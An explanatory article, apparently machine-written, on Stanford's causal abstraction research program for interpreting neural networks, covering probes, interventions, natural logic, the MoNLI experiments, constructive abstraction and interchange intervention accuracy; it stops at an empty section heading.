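# Stanford's causal abstraction program for interpreting neural networks

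## The question the program asks and the ideas it starts from

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a neural network carries out a particular algorithm that a person has written down. Researchers in linguistics, philosophy, psychology and computer science at Stanford University have developed it since 2020, taking its central ideas from causal inference, the study of how to tell what causes what. To test a hypothesis about how a network solves a task, a researcher changes values inside the network while it runs and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour through its internal components.

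A neural network is a long calculation, and anyone who has the file can read each weight (a number that training has fixed) and record each intermediate result for any input. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that, in one sense, we already have all the low-level causal facts about such a system, since vectors, weights and simple functions account for everything it does. But these facts don't give us an understanding of the principles at work. Suppose a network judges whether one sentence follows from another. A researcher can print all the arithmetic that led to a "no" and still not know whether the network compared the meanings of the words or merely responded to the presence of "not". Both procedures would give the same answer for many pairs of sentences.

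Cognitive scientists face a similar difficulty with minds, which they can study through the biochemistry of the brain or through behaviour alone. In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr argued for an intermediate level of description, that of the algorithm, and Geiger and colleagues want the same for networks. Writing a plausible algorithm for a task is often easy, but it is hard to say when the algorithm is a faithful interpretation of a given network and when it is a "just-so" story with no connection to what happens inside. The Stanford group and its critics have also given different answers to the more general question of what a researcher must show before a claim about the inside of a network counts as an explanation of what the network does.

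### Activations, layers and token positions

Most of the networks the program studies are language models. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token position from the previous layer's vectors. In "The dog is not asleep", the vector at "asleep" at first reflects little more than that word and its place in the sentence, but some layers later it may also depend on "not".

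These internal numbers are the network's activations. Unlike the weights, they change with each input. A model with 32 layers that processes a sentence of 20 tokens produces 640 activation vectors, one for each layer and position, and in a large model each vector holds several thousand numbers. So a claim that a network "represents negation" is incomplete without a layer, a token position and some part of the vector there. That part need not be a single entry, often called a neuron. Geiger and colleagues treat it as typical for a concept to be spread over many neurons and for different concepts to share neurons.

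### What a probe can and cannot show

The most obvious way to find out what the activations at some place in a network contain is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a piece of information from them. To look for negation, a researcher would run the network on several thousand sentences, store each sentence's vector at one layer and position, label each sentence by whether it contains a negation, and train the classifier to predict the label from the vector. If the classifier does well on new sentences, those activations contain information about negation in a form that the classifier can extract.

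A probe's high score does not prove that the network uses the information. The probe is trained only on the stored vectors and the labels, so it would score exactly as well if someone deleted every layer above the one in question. Nor does a high score prove that the network computed the property. The words of a sentence determine whether it contains a negation, so a sufficiently powerful probe could compute the answer from whatever traces of the words remain in the vectors.

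In a short talk, *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, Geiger (2023) said that probes, visualizations and certain kinds of feature attribution (scores for how much each part of an input mattered) will not identify the mechanisms researchers are looking for. He called this a "hot take" and did not argue for it. The reasons above support him on probes, but probes are still modestly useful because they take little compute to train and a good score suggests where to look next. A bad score is harder to interpret, because the information may be there in a form that a simple classifier cannot extract.

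### Causal models and interventions

A causal model can define exactly what it means for a system to "use" a piece of information. The model is a set of variables, each with a rule that sets its value from the values of others. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with two variables. *X* is a digit from 0 to 9, and *Y* is true if *X* is greater than 5 and false otherwise. We can add a third variable, *Z*, as the output, which is either "high" or "low". There are two obvious ways to write its rule.

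- Model A: *Z* is "high" if *Y* is true. The digit influences the output only by way of *Y*.
- Model B: *Z* is "high" if *X* is greater than 5. The rule for *Z* goes straight to the digit, and *Y* is a by-product with no further effect.

The two models agree on both *Y* and *Z* for all ten digits, so observation alone can't tell them apart, and a probe for *Y* would be perfect on both. Telling them apart requires an intervention, which means setting a variable by force and recomputing everything downstream.

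| Situation | *Y* | *Z* in model A | *Z* in model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X* = 3 | false | low | low |
| *X* = 8 | true | high | high |
| *X* = 3, with *Y* forced to be true | true | high | low |

Formally, the intervention in the last row replaces the rule for *Y* with a constant and leaves the other rules alone. *X* stays at 3, because setting an effect does not change its cause. The output changes in model A but not in model B. Geiger and colleagues say that one variable depends directly on another if changing the second can change the first while all the other variables are held at some fixed setting. By this definition, the output depends on *Y* in model A but not in model B, however closely *Y* and the output are correlated.

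This kind of intervention, called "hard", overwrites a variable completely. If a concept occupies only part of several neurons, overwriting those neurons would also destroy whatever else they carry. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow a wider class of operations, in which a variable's new rule may depend on its old one. In one of their examples, a variable's rule gives 347, and an operation fixes the tens digit at 9 and keeps the rest, giving 397. The other digits still follow the original rule, but the tens digit has behaved like a variable in its own right. Two such operations on different digits give the same result in either order, and a second operation on the same digit overrides the first. Hard interventions have the same two properties, and Geiger and colleagues treat any set of operations that shares them as a set of hard interventions on a new collection of variables. This allows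 researchers to speak of one component of a network even when no single neuron corresponds to it.

### A network is already a causal model

Researchers know a neural network's causal model from the start, whereas in most sciences the causal model is what they are trying to discover. The network's variables are its inputs, activations and outputs, and the rules are the arithmetic operations with their weights. A researcher can intervene by pausing the computation at a chosen layer, overwriting some activations and letting it continue. The researcher can then rerun the same input with different replacement values, keeping everything else the same.

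Other researchers have applied causal abstraction to weather patterns and human brains, but Geiger and colleagues stress that people who study neural networks are much better placed, because they can measure and manipulate every small variable with perfect precision. A meteorologist cannot set the air pressure over one patch of ocean and rerun the week, and an economist has only one copy of the economy. Geiger and colleagues conclude that claims about the structure of networks should meet the highest standard of falsification by experiment. This standard is demanding for their own field because it removes the usual excuse for basing causal claims on correlations.

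This precision applies to single activations, but the hypotheses people care about concern a few large variables, such as whether the sentence contains a negation, so someone has to propose which activations correspond to which variable. Researchers must also choose what value to put in. A network can be forced into states that no input would produce, and its behaviour there may tell us little about how it normally works. The Stanford group's standard experiment, the interchange intervention, takes the replacement value from a run of the same network on another real input. In his talk, Geiger distinguished this from steering a model or jittering its activations, where the researcher puts in other kinds of values.

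### The people and where they work

The program developed across several departments. Atticus Geiger, its most frequent first author, did his doctorate in linguistics from 2019 to 2023. His curriculum vitae lists Christopher Potts, a linguist, and Thomas Icard, a philosopher, as his advisers, and Noah Goodman as a further mentor. Icard holds a chair in philosophy and a courtesy appointment in computer science, and he taught a course on mechanistic interpretability in spring 2026, according to his Stanford profile. Goodman's Stanford page lists him as a professor of both psychology and computer science. Zhengxuan Wu, who did much of the work on large language models and on software, was a doctoral student in computer science under Potts and Christopher Manning, according to an older page by Wu.

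In October 2023 Geiger started the Pr(Ai)²R Group (Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research), a remote non-profit. Open Philanthropy recommended $737,000 in funding over two years for research, open course materials and a mentorship program (*Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group*). The journal version of the group's main theoretical paper, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), has four authors from the new group and seven from Stanford.

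Several of these people now work partly or wholly elsewhere. Wu finished his dissertation in 2026 and does interpretability research at Google DeepMind. Icard is spending the 2026–27 academic year at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Geiger's position is less clear. His undated personal website lists him as head of the Pr(Ai)²R Group and doesn't mention Goodfire, but Goodfire's *Stanford Guest Lectures* lists him as one of the company's lecturers in a Stanford course in autumn 2025, and Goodfire lists a May 2026 research post with him as first author. Goodman co-founded the AI company humans&, according to eWeek's *This $4.4B AI Startup, Backed by Jeff Bezos, Focuses on Human Workers*. The company announced a $480 million seed round in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly launched AI startup Humans& raises $480M round backed by Nvidia, GV* (2026).

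### Landmarks, 2020 to 2026

The dates are for formal publication and come from Geiger's curriculum vitae and three author pages on the bibliographic site ML Anthology (*Geiger, Atticus*; *Icard, Thomas*; and *Wu, Zhengxuan*). Some of the papers circulated as preprints well before then.

- 2020: Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Potts test whether networks that judge inferences embed a theory of word meaning and negation.
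- 2021: Geiger, Hanson Lu, Icard and Potts publish *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*.
- 2022: *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* turns the test into a way of training networks.
- 2023: *Interpretability at Scale* takes the method to Alpaca, a language model that follows instructions.
- 2024: The paper on distributed alignment search, a method that learns where in a network a variable lies, appears at a conference on causal learning.
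- 2024: Wu, Geiger, Arora and colleagues (2024) present pyvene, an open-source library for interventions on networks.
- 2025: The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* publishes the general theory, 28 months after its submission.
- 2026: Geiger and collaborators outside Stanford publish *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*.

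## Roots in formal semantics and the philosophy of causation

The first paper on that list, from 2020, combined two fields that had developed largely apart from neural network research. Its algorithm for judging whether one sentence follows from another came from formal semantics, the branch of linguistics that uses logic to study meaning. Its test of whether a network follows that algorithm came from the philosophy of causation. Potts had worked mainly on formal semantics, and Icard had published in both fields.

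### Monotonicity and natural logic

"Kim is dancing" entails "Kim is moving" because anyone who dances moves, so the second sentence must be true if the first is. Negating both sentences reverses the entailment. "Kim is not moving" entails "Kim is not dancing", but "Kim is not dancing" doesn't entail "Kim is not moving", because Kim could be walking.

Semanticists explain this by treating "not" as a function that takes one meaning and returns another. *Recent Progress on Monotonicity* (Icard and Moss, 2014) orders meanings so that *a* ≤ *b* means that *a* is at least as specific as *b* or, for sentences, that *a* entails *b*. A function *f* is monotone if *a* ≤ *b* always gives *f*(*a*) ≤ *f*(*b*), and antitone, or "downward monotone", if *a* ≤ *b* always gives *f*(*b*) ≤ *f*(*a*). "Not" is antitone, so dance ≤ move gives not(move) ≤ not(dance). A minus sign also reverses the order of numbers,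 since 3 < 4 but −4 < −3.

"Every" is antitone in its first position and monotone in its second, so "Every aardvark sees a hyena" entails "Every brave aardvark sees a hyena" and "Every aardvark sees a carnivore". "Most" is neither monotone nor antitone in its first position, because what is true of most aardvarks may not be true of most brave ones, and vice versa.

*An extended model of natural logic* (MacCartney and Manning, 2009) describes a procedure for working out whether one sentence entails another. It starts with the relation between the two words that differ and carries it up through the structure of the sentence, reversing it at every antitone expression. For example, "Nobody can enter without pants" entails "Nobody can enter without clothes". Pants are a kind of clothes, "without" reverses that relation, "can" leaves it unchanged, and "nobody" reverses it again, so the two reversals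 cancel.

Inference of this kind, which works on the wording of sentences without translating them into a formal language, is called natural logic. It dates back to Aristotle's syllogisms. MacCartney and Manning intended it as a middle way between two kinds of computer system. Systems that translated everything into first-order logic were precise but rarely produced an answer, and one of them had found proofs for fewer than 4% of the problems in a standard test. Systems that measured the similarity of two sentences always gave an answer, but they easily made mistakes when the sentences contained words such as "not" and "every".

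MacCartney and Manning also added relations of exclusion, such as the one between "cat" and "dog", which let their model derive "Stimpy is not a poodle" from "Stimpy is a cat" in three edits. Changing "cat" to "dog" gives a sentence that excludes the original. Inserting "not" turns exclusion into entailment, since a cat is not a dog. Changing "dog" to the more specific "poodle" preserves entailment because the word comes under "not". Their program got 70% of the single-premise problems right in one test suite and missed only one problem in the section on quantifiers. On a second suite, with longer and more natural texts, it scored 59% on a yes-or-no question.

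Natural logic covers a small part of language exactly. This exactness mattered for later work on networks because it gave researchers an algorithm with an intermediate step. The algorithm first determines the relation between the two words, and then the effect of the context. Researchers can check whether anything inside a network corresponds to the result of the first step.

### Systematicity and Potts's case for networks

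Many cognitive scientists doubted that neural networks could have such structure. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human understanding is systematic: anyone who understands "the puppy loves Sandy" also understands "Sandy loves the puppy". They attributed this to the mind's ability to recombine known parts by rule. They argued that the neural networks of their day gave no reason to expect such connections, since one could build a network that handled the first sentence but not the second. A systematic network might simply be implementing a system of rules. Finding out whether it is would require looking inside the network, because two networks with the same behaviour might differ in whether they implement the rules.

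Potts, a semanticist, favored neural networks and wanted his colleagues to use them too. *A case for deep learning in semantics* (Potts, 2018) begins with the philosopher David Lewis's advice that to say what a meaning is, we should first ask what it does and then find something that does that. Lewis and his contemporaries chose functions from logic. Potts argued that vectors of numbers, combined by learned weights, could serve many of the same purposes.

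He illustrated this with a toy example in which each word has two numbers, one for how positive it is and one for how intense. "Terrible" is (−1.00, 1.00) and "not" is (−0.10, 0.10). A single grid of weights combines any two words, and for "not terrible" it gives (−0.85, 0.75), which is less negative and less intense than "terrible" alone. Even in this small example, most of the effect of negation lies in the grid of weights, which every phrase shares, and hardly any in the vector for "not".

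Potts also disputed the usual argument for compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a phrase depends only on its parts and the rule that combines them. He wrote that speakers understand new combinations in predictable ways, but that their interpretations could be systematic and still depend partly on the speaker and the situation. If he is right, systematic behaviour does not prove that a system's internal structure is compositional, and researchers have to look for that structure directly.

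He acknowledged that nobody has a solid intuitive grasp of what the numbers in a learned vector mean, and that researchers might have to settle for probing for particular properties. Samuel Bowman's 2016 Stanford dissertation had shown that even highly effective models of inference can fail to capture the monotonicity of quantifiers.

### Interventions, levels and programs

From the philosophy of causation, the program draws on interventionism, which the philosopher James Woodward set out in *Making Things Happen* (2003) and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed mathematically. On this account, *X* causes *Y* if some intervention on *X* would change *Y*. A barometer's needle drops before a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't change the weather, so the needle's drop doesn't cause the storm. Explaining an outcome therefore means identifying what would have made it different.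 Geiger and colleagues cite both men in their general theory and, for many purposes, take this kind of causal explanation as the model of what an explanation of an AI system should be.

Interventionism suits the study of algorithms because anything can count as a variable if someone can say what it would mean to change it. The relation between two words can be a cause, just as a voltage can. Interventionism therefore fits Marr's algorithmic level, which lies between the function a system computes and the physical machinery that computes it. For example, a child who adds in columns on paper and a calculator that adds in binary compute the same function by different algorithms. In a neural network, test scores are evidence about the function, and the weights and activations are the machinery. Claims about the algorithm need a different kind of evidence, which interventions can provide if the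 algorithm itself has causal structure.

Icard's *From Programs to Causal Models* (2017) explains what it means for a program to serve as a causal model. Pearl's models are sets of equations, and a prediction is a solution to all of them, whereas Icard uses a running program. An intervention produces a new program that sets some variables to chosen values and holds them there for the whole run, regardless of the original instructions. Icard took his test for whether one variable directly causes another from Woodward, and the definition of direct dependence that Geiger and colleagues later adopted rests on the same idea.

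Icard was writing about the meaning of conditional sentences, not neural networks. In his main example, Bea and Cam are both willing to help their neighbour Alf, but neither wants to go if the other is going. When Alf gets into trouble, each looks out, sees nobody on the way, gets ready and leaves without looking again. It seems true that if Alf were in trouble, Bea and Cam would both go, and also that if Alf were in trouble and Bea were already going, Cam would stay at home. A four-line program gives both results. If it starts with Alf in trouble, both neighbours go, but if "Bea goes" is also held fixed from the beginning, Cam sees her and stays at home.

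Pearl's equations cannot give both answers unless the order of events is written into them, because forcing a variable to the value it would have had anyway does not change the solution. Icard did not claim that programs capture causation better in general, and he expected the difference not to matter in most examples. Geiger and colleagues returned to equations in the general theory they published later. Stanford's program kept the 2017 paper's idea that a researcher can ask of an algorithm, as of any causal system, what would happen if one of its variables had a different value.

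### A dataset built around "not"

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) brought these strands together in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*. They studied natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the first entails the second. They built MoNLI, a dataset of 2,678 such pairs, from sentences in SNLI, a large collection of inference problems that Potts had helped to create. They replaced a noun in a sentence with a more general or more specific one, using the lexical database WordNet. Each replacement gave two examples, one in each direction. "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", but the reverse pair is labeled "neutral", meaning that the premise doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true.

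In 1,202 of the examples, the noun falls within the scope of "not", which reverses the relation between the two nouns. In the other 1,476, nothing reverses it. Geiger and colleagues edited the examples by hand and removed the unnatural ones. Since both the sentences and the replacement nouns occur in SNLI's training data, they could rule out unfamiliar vocabulary as the reason for a model's failure.

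They tested four models trained on SNLI: two simple baselines (CBOW and BiLSTM), a stronger specialised model (ESIM), and BERT, a general language model from Google that had already learned from large amounts of text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a small amount of new data, here examples with "not". The scores after fine-tuning are for held-out examples only.

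| Model | SNLI, before | MoNLI without "not", before | MoNLI with "not", before | MoNLI with "not", after | SNLI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 78.9 | 64.6 | 22.9 | 95.5 | 65.9 |
| BiLSTM | 81.6 | 73.2 | 37.9 | 93.5 | 74.6 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 86.6 | 39.4 | 96.2 | 56.9 |
| BERT | 90.8 | 94.4 | 2.2 | 90.0 | 90.5 |

BERT's 2.2% is far below the roughly 50% that guessing would give. A model that compared the two nouns correctly but ignored "not" would score about this low, because it would be wrong on nearly every negated example. Geiger and colleagues traced the failure to the training data. Only 38 examples in SNLI have a negation in both sentences. Adding a second corpus with about 18,000 such examples hardly changed the results, perhaps because those examples don't require this kind of reasoning either.

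For the fine-tuning, they split the negated examples so that no noun substituted in the test portion was also substituted in training. This meant a model could not succeed by memorising which pairs of words reverse under "not". All four models passed, but only BERT did so without losing much of its accuracy on SNLI. A BERT with general language training but without SNLI training did even better on the negated examples (96.7%), while one with no earlier training reached 62.3%. This suggests that BERT learned which words are more specific from its general training.

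By the paper's count, 152 of the 200 test examples concern dogs or buildings, so the variety was modest. Geiger and colleagues' more basic reservation was that the result is weak evidence about structure, because no formal relationship connects solving a generalisation task with having any particular internal organisation. This is the problem Fodor and Pylyshyn raised, and Geiger and colleagues concluded that settling it would take evidence from inside the model.

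### Looking for one variable in 36 places

Their target was INFER, an algorithm that implements a simplified version of natural logic with only one reversing word. It has one intermediate variable, *lexrel* (lexical relation).

1. Set *lexrel* to the relation between the two nouns: forward entailment if the premise has the more specific one, reverse entailment if the hypothesis has it.
2. If the sentences contain "not", return the opposite of *lexrel*.
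3. Otherwise return *lexrel*.

An algorithm that checked for "not" first, swapped the two nouns if it found one, and then compared them would also get MoNLI right. It would give the same answers as INFER without computing the plain relation between the nouns in a negated example. So a perfect score would not show which of the two algorithms a network uses, if it uses either.

Geiger and colleagues considered 36 vectors where BERT might store *lexrel*, one for each of three tokens in each of its 12 layers. The tokens were the noun in the premise, its replacement in the hypothesis, and a special marker at the start of the input, from which BERT's final answer is read.

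Geiger and colleagues first trained a small linear probe for each place. To guard against probes that merely memorise, they also trained probes on random labels and measured how much better the real ones did, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang call selectivity. The probes for *lexrel* did well at 34 of the 36 places, all but the start marker in the first two layers, and the probes for INFER's final answer did well at 32. At the start marker in layers 3 and 4, a probe could recover *lexrel* but not yet the answer, a faint clue that BERT computed *lexrel* first. Otherwise the probes ruled out almost nothing, so the team turned to interventions.

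### The first interchange interventions

Their next experiment was the first use of the interchange intervention. They swapped a single vector between BERT's runs on two MoNLI examples and compared BERT's answer with INFER's when the value of *lexrel* was swapped in the same way.

Suppose the base input is a negated pair with "trees" in the premise and "elms" in the hypothesis. *Lexrel* is reverse entailment, "not" flips it, and the correct label is "entailment". The vector swapped in comes from a pair without negation, with "pugs" in the premise and "dogs" in the hypothesis, where *lexrel* is forward entailment. If the vector holds *lexrel* and the rest of BERT treats it as INFER does, the "not" in the base input will flip the new value and change the answer to "neutral". If BERT instead handled "not" before comparing the nouns, as in the rival algorithm, the swapped-in relation would go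 straight to the output and the answer would stay "entailment". A swap can therefore distinguish two hypotheses that no ordinary accuracy test could.

Testing every pair of examples at one place takes about 7 million swaps, and testing all 36 places would have taken almost 300 million. That was too much computation, so Geiger and colleagues ran a random sample of swaps at each place and chose the most promising place, the vector for the hypothesis noun in layer 3. They ran the full set only there.

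BERT did not match INFER across the whole dataset, so they looked for groups of examples within which every swap gave the answer that INFER predicts. They treated each example as a point and connected two points if the swaps between them gave the predicted answers. A group in which every point is connected to every other is called a clique. Finding the largest clique is intractable in general, so they used a shortcut that discards the worst-connected points until only a clique remains. They also required that some swaps in the group change the answer. Otherwise, a group could consist entirely of examples with the same relation, where INFER predicts no change, and a vector that BERT ignored would pass.

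Geiger and colleagues found separate groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. For comparison, they calculated the expected number of cliques of size *k* among *n* points if a coin toss decided each connection. It is C(*n*, *k*) × 2^(−*k*(*k*−1)/2), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* points from *n*. For *n* = 2,678 and *k* above 20 this is less than 10⁻⁸, so coin tosses would almost certainly not produce groups this large. This is a weak test, though, because swaps between examples with the same relation should not change the answer, and a network will often meet that condition for uninteresting reasons. The swaps that do change the answer provide most of the evidence, and the paper reports many of them in each group.

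### Why only "partially"

Together the four groups contain 245 examples, about 9% of MoNLI, and the result covers swaps within each group but not between groups. Geiger and colleagues therefore claimed that BERT "at least partially" embeds a theory of lexical entailment and negation. They argued that the experiment doesn't show BERT departing from INFER on the remaining examples, since they had fully tested only one place and their shortcut may have missed larger groups. BERT might also store *lexrel* in different places for different inputs, or in only part of a vector, in which case swapping the whole vector would disturb other things too.

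All of these are real possibilities, but they make the claim hard to refute, because any failed swap can be blamed on an incomplete search. The groups have a related weakness: an example belongs to a group because its swaps succeeded, so the experiment identified the inputs on which the hypothesis holds only after the results were in. There is some evidence that the groups are not arbitrary. The largest draws on only 13 of the 69 distinct specific nouns (hyponyms) in MoNLI, so its members are related in meaning. That would fit a network that has learned the relation for some families of words and not for others, although Geiger and colleagues did not predict which new examples would join the group.

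They also wrote that the method was "not yet formally grounded". They had a procedure and an equation that it should satisfy, and Icard's paper justified treating INFER as a causal model. But they had no theory of what it means for a causal model with one intermediate variable to correctly describe a network with thousands of activations, so they could not prove that passing the test would show that the description was correct. A year later, in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) took that theory from recent work on causal models at different levels of detail. They kept the search for cliques and applied it to a harder dataset, whose labels come from an implementation of MacCartney and Manning's natural logic.

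## Causal abstraction and the interchange intervention

The theory that the 2020 paper lacked already existed for other kinds of system. Specialists in causal inference had asked when two causal models at different levels of detail agree, such as one that describes the Pacific by the temperature at thousands of points and one that describes it by whether an El Niño is under way. In 2017 Paul Rubenstein and colleagues defined a relation called exact transformation, which requires the two models to give matching results for corresponding interventions. In 2019 Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined a stricter relation, constructive abstraction, in which each variable of the coarse model stands for its own cluster of variables in the detailed one. In 2021 the Stanford group used constructive abstraction to define what it means for an algorithm to describe a network.

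Geiger and colleagues gave two reasons for this choice in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. A cluster can be a whole vector of neurons, and the coarse model can have far fewer causal connections than the detailed one. So an algorithm whose steps each use two earlier results can describe a network in which every neuron affects every neuron in the next layer.

The Stanford version is simpler than its predecessors. It leaves out probability because a trained network computes the same values every time it receives the same input. It is also more permissive, since Geiger and colleagues allow some states of the detailed model to have no counterpart in the coarse one, whereas Beckers and Halpern required a counterpart for every state.

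### One task, an algorithm and a network

Geiger and colleagues explain the definitions with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The answer is True if both pairs are equal or both are unequal, and False otherwise. For example, (triangle, square, triangle, square) is True because both pairs are unequal.

The obvious algorithm, *H*, has two intermediate variables. *Y*₁ is True if the first two objects are the same, *Y*₂ is True if the last two are, and the output *Z* is True if *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ have the same value.

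They also built a small neural network, *L*, by hand to solve the same task. Each object enters as a pair of numbers, so there are eight input neurons. The first hidden layer has eight neurons, four of which depend on the first pair of objects and four on the second. Together they determine two quantities: *p*, the size of the difference between the first two objects' codes, and *q*, the same for the last two. An equal pair has a difference of 0. The rest of the network computes

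|*p* − *q*| − (1 − ε)*p* − (1 − ε)*q*

where ε is a small positive number. The result is positive if exactly one pair is unequal, and otherwise it is zero or negative, so its sign settles the answer. Suppose the code for a triangle is (1, 0), the code for a square is (0, 1), and ε is 0.1. Two different shapes then have a difference of 2.

| First pair | Second pair | *p* | *q* | Result | Answer |
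|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | True |
| equal | unequal | 0 | 2 | 0.2 | False |
| unequal | equal | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | False |
| unequal | unequal | 2 | 2 | −3.6 | True |

It seems natural to say that the network compares the pairs and then compares the results, even though no neuron has the value "True" or "False" until the end. The definitions make this description precise.

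### Alignment

An alignment has two parts. The first is a partition, which divides the network's variables into groups that don't overlap. Each variable of the algorithm gets one non-empty group, and a leftover group, which may be empty, holds the network variables that correspond to nothing in the algorithm. In the example, *Y*₁ gets the first four neurons of the first hidden layer and *Y*₂ gets the other four. Each input variable gets its two input neurons, *Z* gets the output neurons, and the remaining hidden neurons are left over.

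The second part is a set of maps, one per group, that translate activations into values of the algorithm's variable. The map for *Y*₁ sends a pattern of four activations to True if equal pairs produce it and to False if unequal pairs produce it. It is undefined for patterns that no input produces. Each map must also reach every value of its variable, so a group of neurons whose activations never change cannot represent a variable with two values.

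Researchers choose the partition and a translation for the inputs, and a rule from Geiger and colleagues determines the maps for the inside of the network. They run the network and the algorithm on each input and map the activations in each group to the value the corresponding variable takes. The rule fails if two inputs produce identical activations in a group but different values of the algorithm's variable, in which case the proposed alignment is wrong.

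### Constructive abstraction

With an alignment in place, there are two ways to find out what an intervention does. One is to intervene on the network, let it finish, and translate the resulting activations into the algorithm's terms. The other is to translate the intervention first and then carry it out on the algorithm. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if both routes always end in the same place:

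τ(*L* after *i*) = *H* after ω(*i*), for every intervention *i* that has a translation

Here τ translates the complete state of the network, group by group, and ω translates interventions. Mathematicians draw this condition as a square with the two models on opposite sides and say that the diagram commutes when the equation holds. For the empty intervention, which changes nothing, the equation requires the algorithm to match the network's translated state on an ordinary run. The other interventions test whether the internal variables play their roles in the algorithm.

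Constructive abstraction requires the network and the algorithm to agree on every variable of the algorithm, not only the output, and a single counterexample refutes it. Full agreement on outputs therefore does not guarantee constructive abstraction, a gap that later critics examined.

### The interchange intervention by hand

The equation quantifies over interventions, and the maps determine which ones to test. A pattern of hidden activations has a meaning only if some input produces it, so the replacement values must come from runs on real inputs, as they did when Geiger and colleagues swapped vectors between MoNLI examples in 2020. The interventions to test are therefore interchange interventions, in which the network runs on a base input while one group of activations is set to the values it takes on a source input. The general definition also allows several sources at once, each supplying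 values for a different group.

Suppose the base is (triangle, triangle, triangle, square) and the source is (square, triangle, triangle, triangle). In the algorithm, the base gives *Y*₁ = True and *Y*₂ = False, so the output is False. The source gives *Y*₁ = False and *Y*₂ = True, so its output is also False. If we run the base with *Y*₁ taken from the source, both variables are False, and because they match, the output becomes True.

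In the network, the base has *p* = 0 and *q* = 2, and the source has *p* = 2 and *q* = 0. Copying the first four hidden neurons from the source run into the base run gives *p* = 2 and *q* = 2. The resulting value is −3.6 and the answer is True, as the algorithm predicts. Both inputs give False on their own, so the new answer must come from combining the source's result for one pair with the base's result for the other, not from copying the source's answer.

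The 3⁴ = 81 possible inputs give 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources, one for each intermediate variable. Geiger and colleagues supply code that checks the equation for this network, and it holds throughout because they designed the network to satisfy it. They note that reading the weights of a network trained on the same task gives no insight into whether it implements *H*. To find the algorithm in the trained network, they needed a method that learns a rotation of the activations.

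### What an alignment leaves out

Geiger and colleagues prove that any alignment can be broken down into three operations, applied in order. Marginalization removes the variables that the alignment leaves out and connects their causes directly to their effects. Variable merge turns each remaining group into a single variable, whose value is the group's whole pattern of activations. Value merge then merges the patterns that the alignment maps to the same value.

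They illustrate these steps with a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂. Its three hidden neurons compute max(*x*₁ − *x*₂, 0), max(*x*₂ − *x*₁, 0) and *x*₁ + *x*₂, and the output is half their sum. For 7 and 4, the neurons are 3, 0 and 11, and the output is 7. Marginalizing the third neuron makes the output depend directly on the inputs. Merging the other two neurons gives one variable with the value (3, 0), and merging that variable's values keeps only the fact that the first number is larger. The result is an algorithm that determines which number is larger and returns it.

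Geiger and colleagues present this algorithm as a constructive abstraction of the network, but the two give different outputs under an interchange intervention. Let the base be (2, 9) and the source (7, 4). The algorithm takes from the source the result that the first number is larger, so it returns the base's first number, 2. The network takes 3 and 0 from the source and 2 + 9 = 11 from the base, so it outputs 7. The outputs differ because the network uses the size of the gap between the numbers, which value merge discards. Value merge causes no such problem in hierarchical equality, where the answer depends only on whether *p* and *q* are zero.

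Value merge is also the step with the clearest philosophical roots. Stephen Yablo imagined a bird trained to peck at anything red, which then pecks at a crimson target. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson wrongly suggests that it would not have pecked at scarlet. "Red" is the better explanation because it is proportional to the effect. Following Yablo and Woodward, Geiger and colleagues hold that a model's level of detail should allow this kind of proportionality. In their framework, a good high-level model therefore omits differences that don't affect the outcome, and interventions can reveal when it has omitted one that does.

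### Interchange intervention accuracy

For a network that nobody built by hand, the equation almost never holds without exception. In 2022 the group introduced interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. For *N* swaps,

IIA = (1/*N*) × Σ 1[network's output after swap *i* = algorithm's output after the matching swap]

where the term in brackets counts 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy, measured against the algorithm's answers.

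A network with perfect ordinary accuracy can have very low IIA. Geiger and colleagues built an example in 2021 to show that probes can mislead. The network adds three digits, *x*, *y* and *z*, and has three hidden neurons. The first holds *x* + *y*, the second holds *x* + *y* + *z*, and the third holds *z*. The output copies the second neuron and ignores the other two. The hypothesis is that the network first adds *x* and *y* and then adds *z* to the sum.

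A probe would recover *x* + *y* perfectly from the first neuron. In one test of the hypothesis, the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6). Using the source's intermediate sum, the algorithm gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Replacing the first neuron's value with its value from the source has no effect on the network, which still answers 6. The outputs match only when *x* + *y* is the same in both inputs, which is true of 670 in every 10,000 combinations, so IIA is 6.7%. If we align the intermediate sum with the middle neuron instead, the swap also brings in the source's *z*, so the outputs match only when both inputs have the same *z*, which happens 10% of the time. No other group of hidden neurons does better.

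Such a low score is easy to recognize as a failure because the task has many possible answers. In hierarchical equality, a network that was always right but ignored the neurons assigned to *Y*₁ would have an IIA of 56% if all inputs were equally likely. Two random inputs agree about whether the first pair is equal in five cases out of nine, and in those cases the algorithm predicts no change. An IIA of 56% would therefore not be evidence that those neurons encode *Y*₁. If the researcher tested only swaps that should change the answer, the same network would score zero. An IIA is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of swaps tested and the score an irrelevant location would get.

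### The 2021 study

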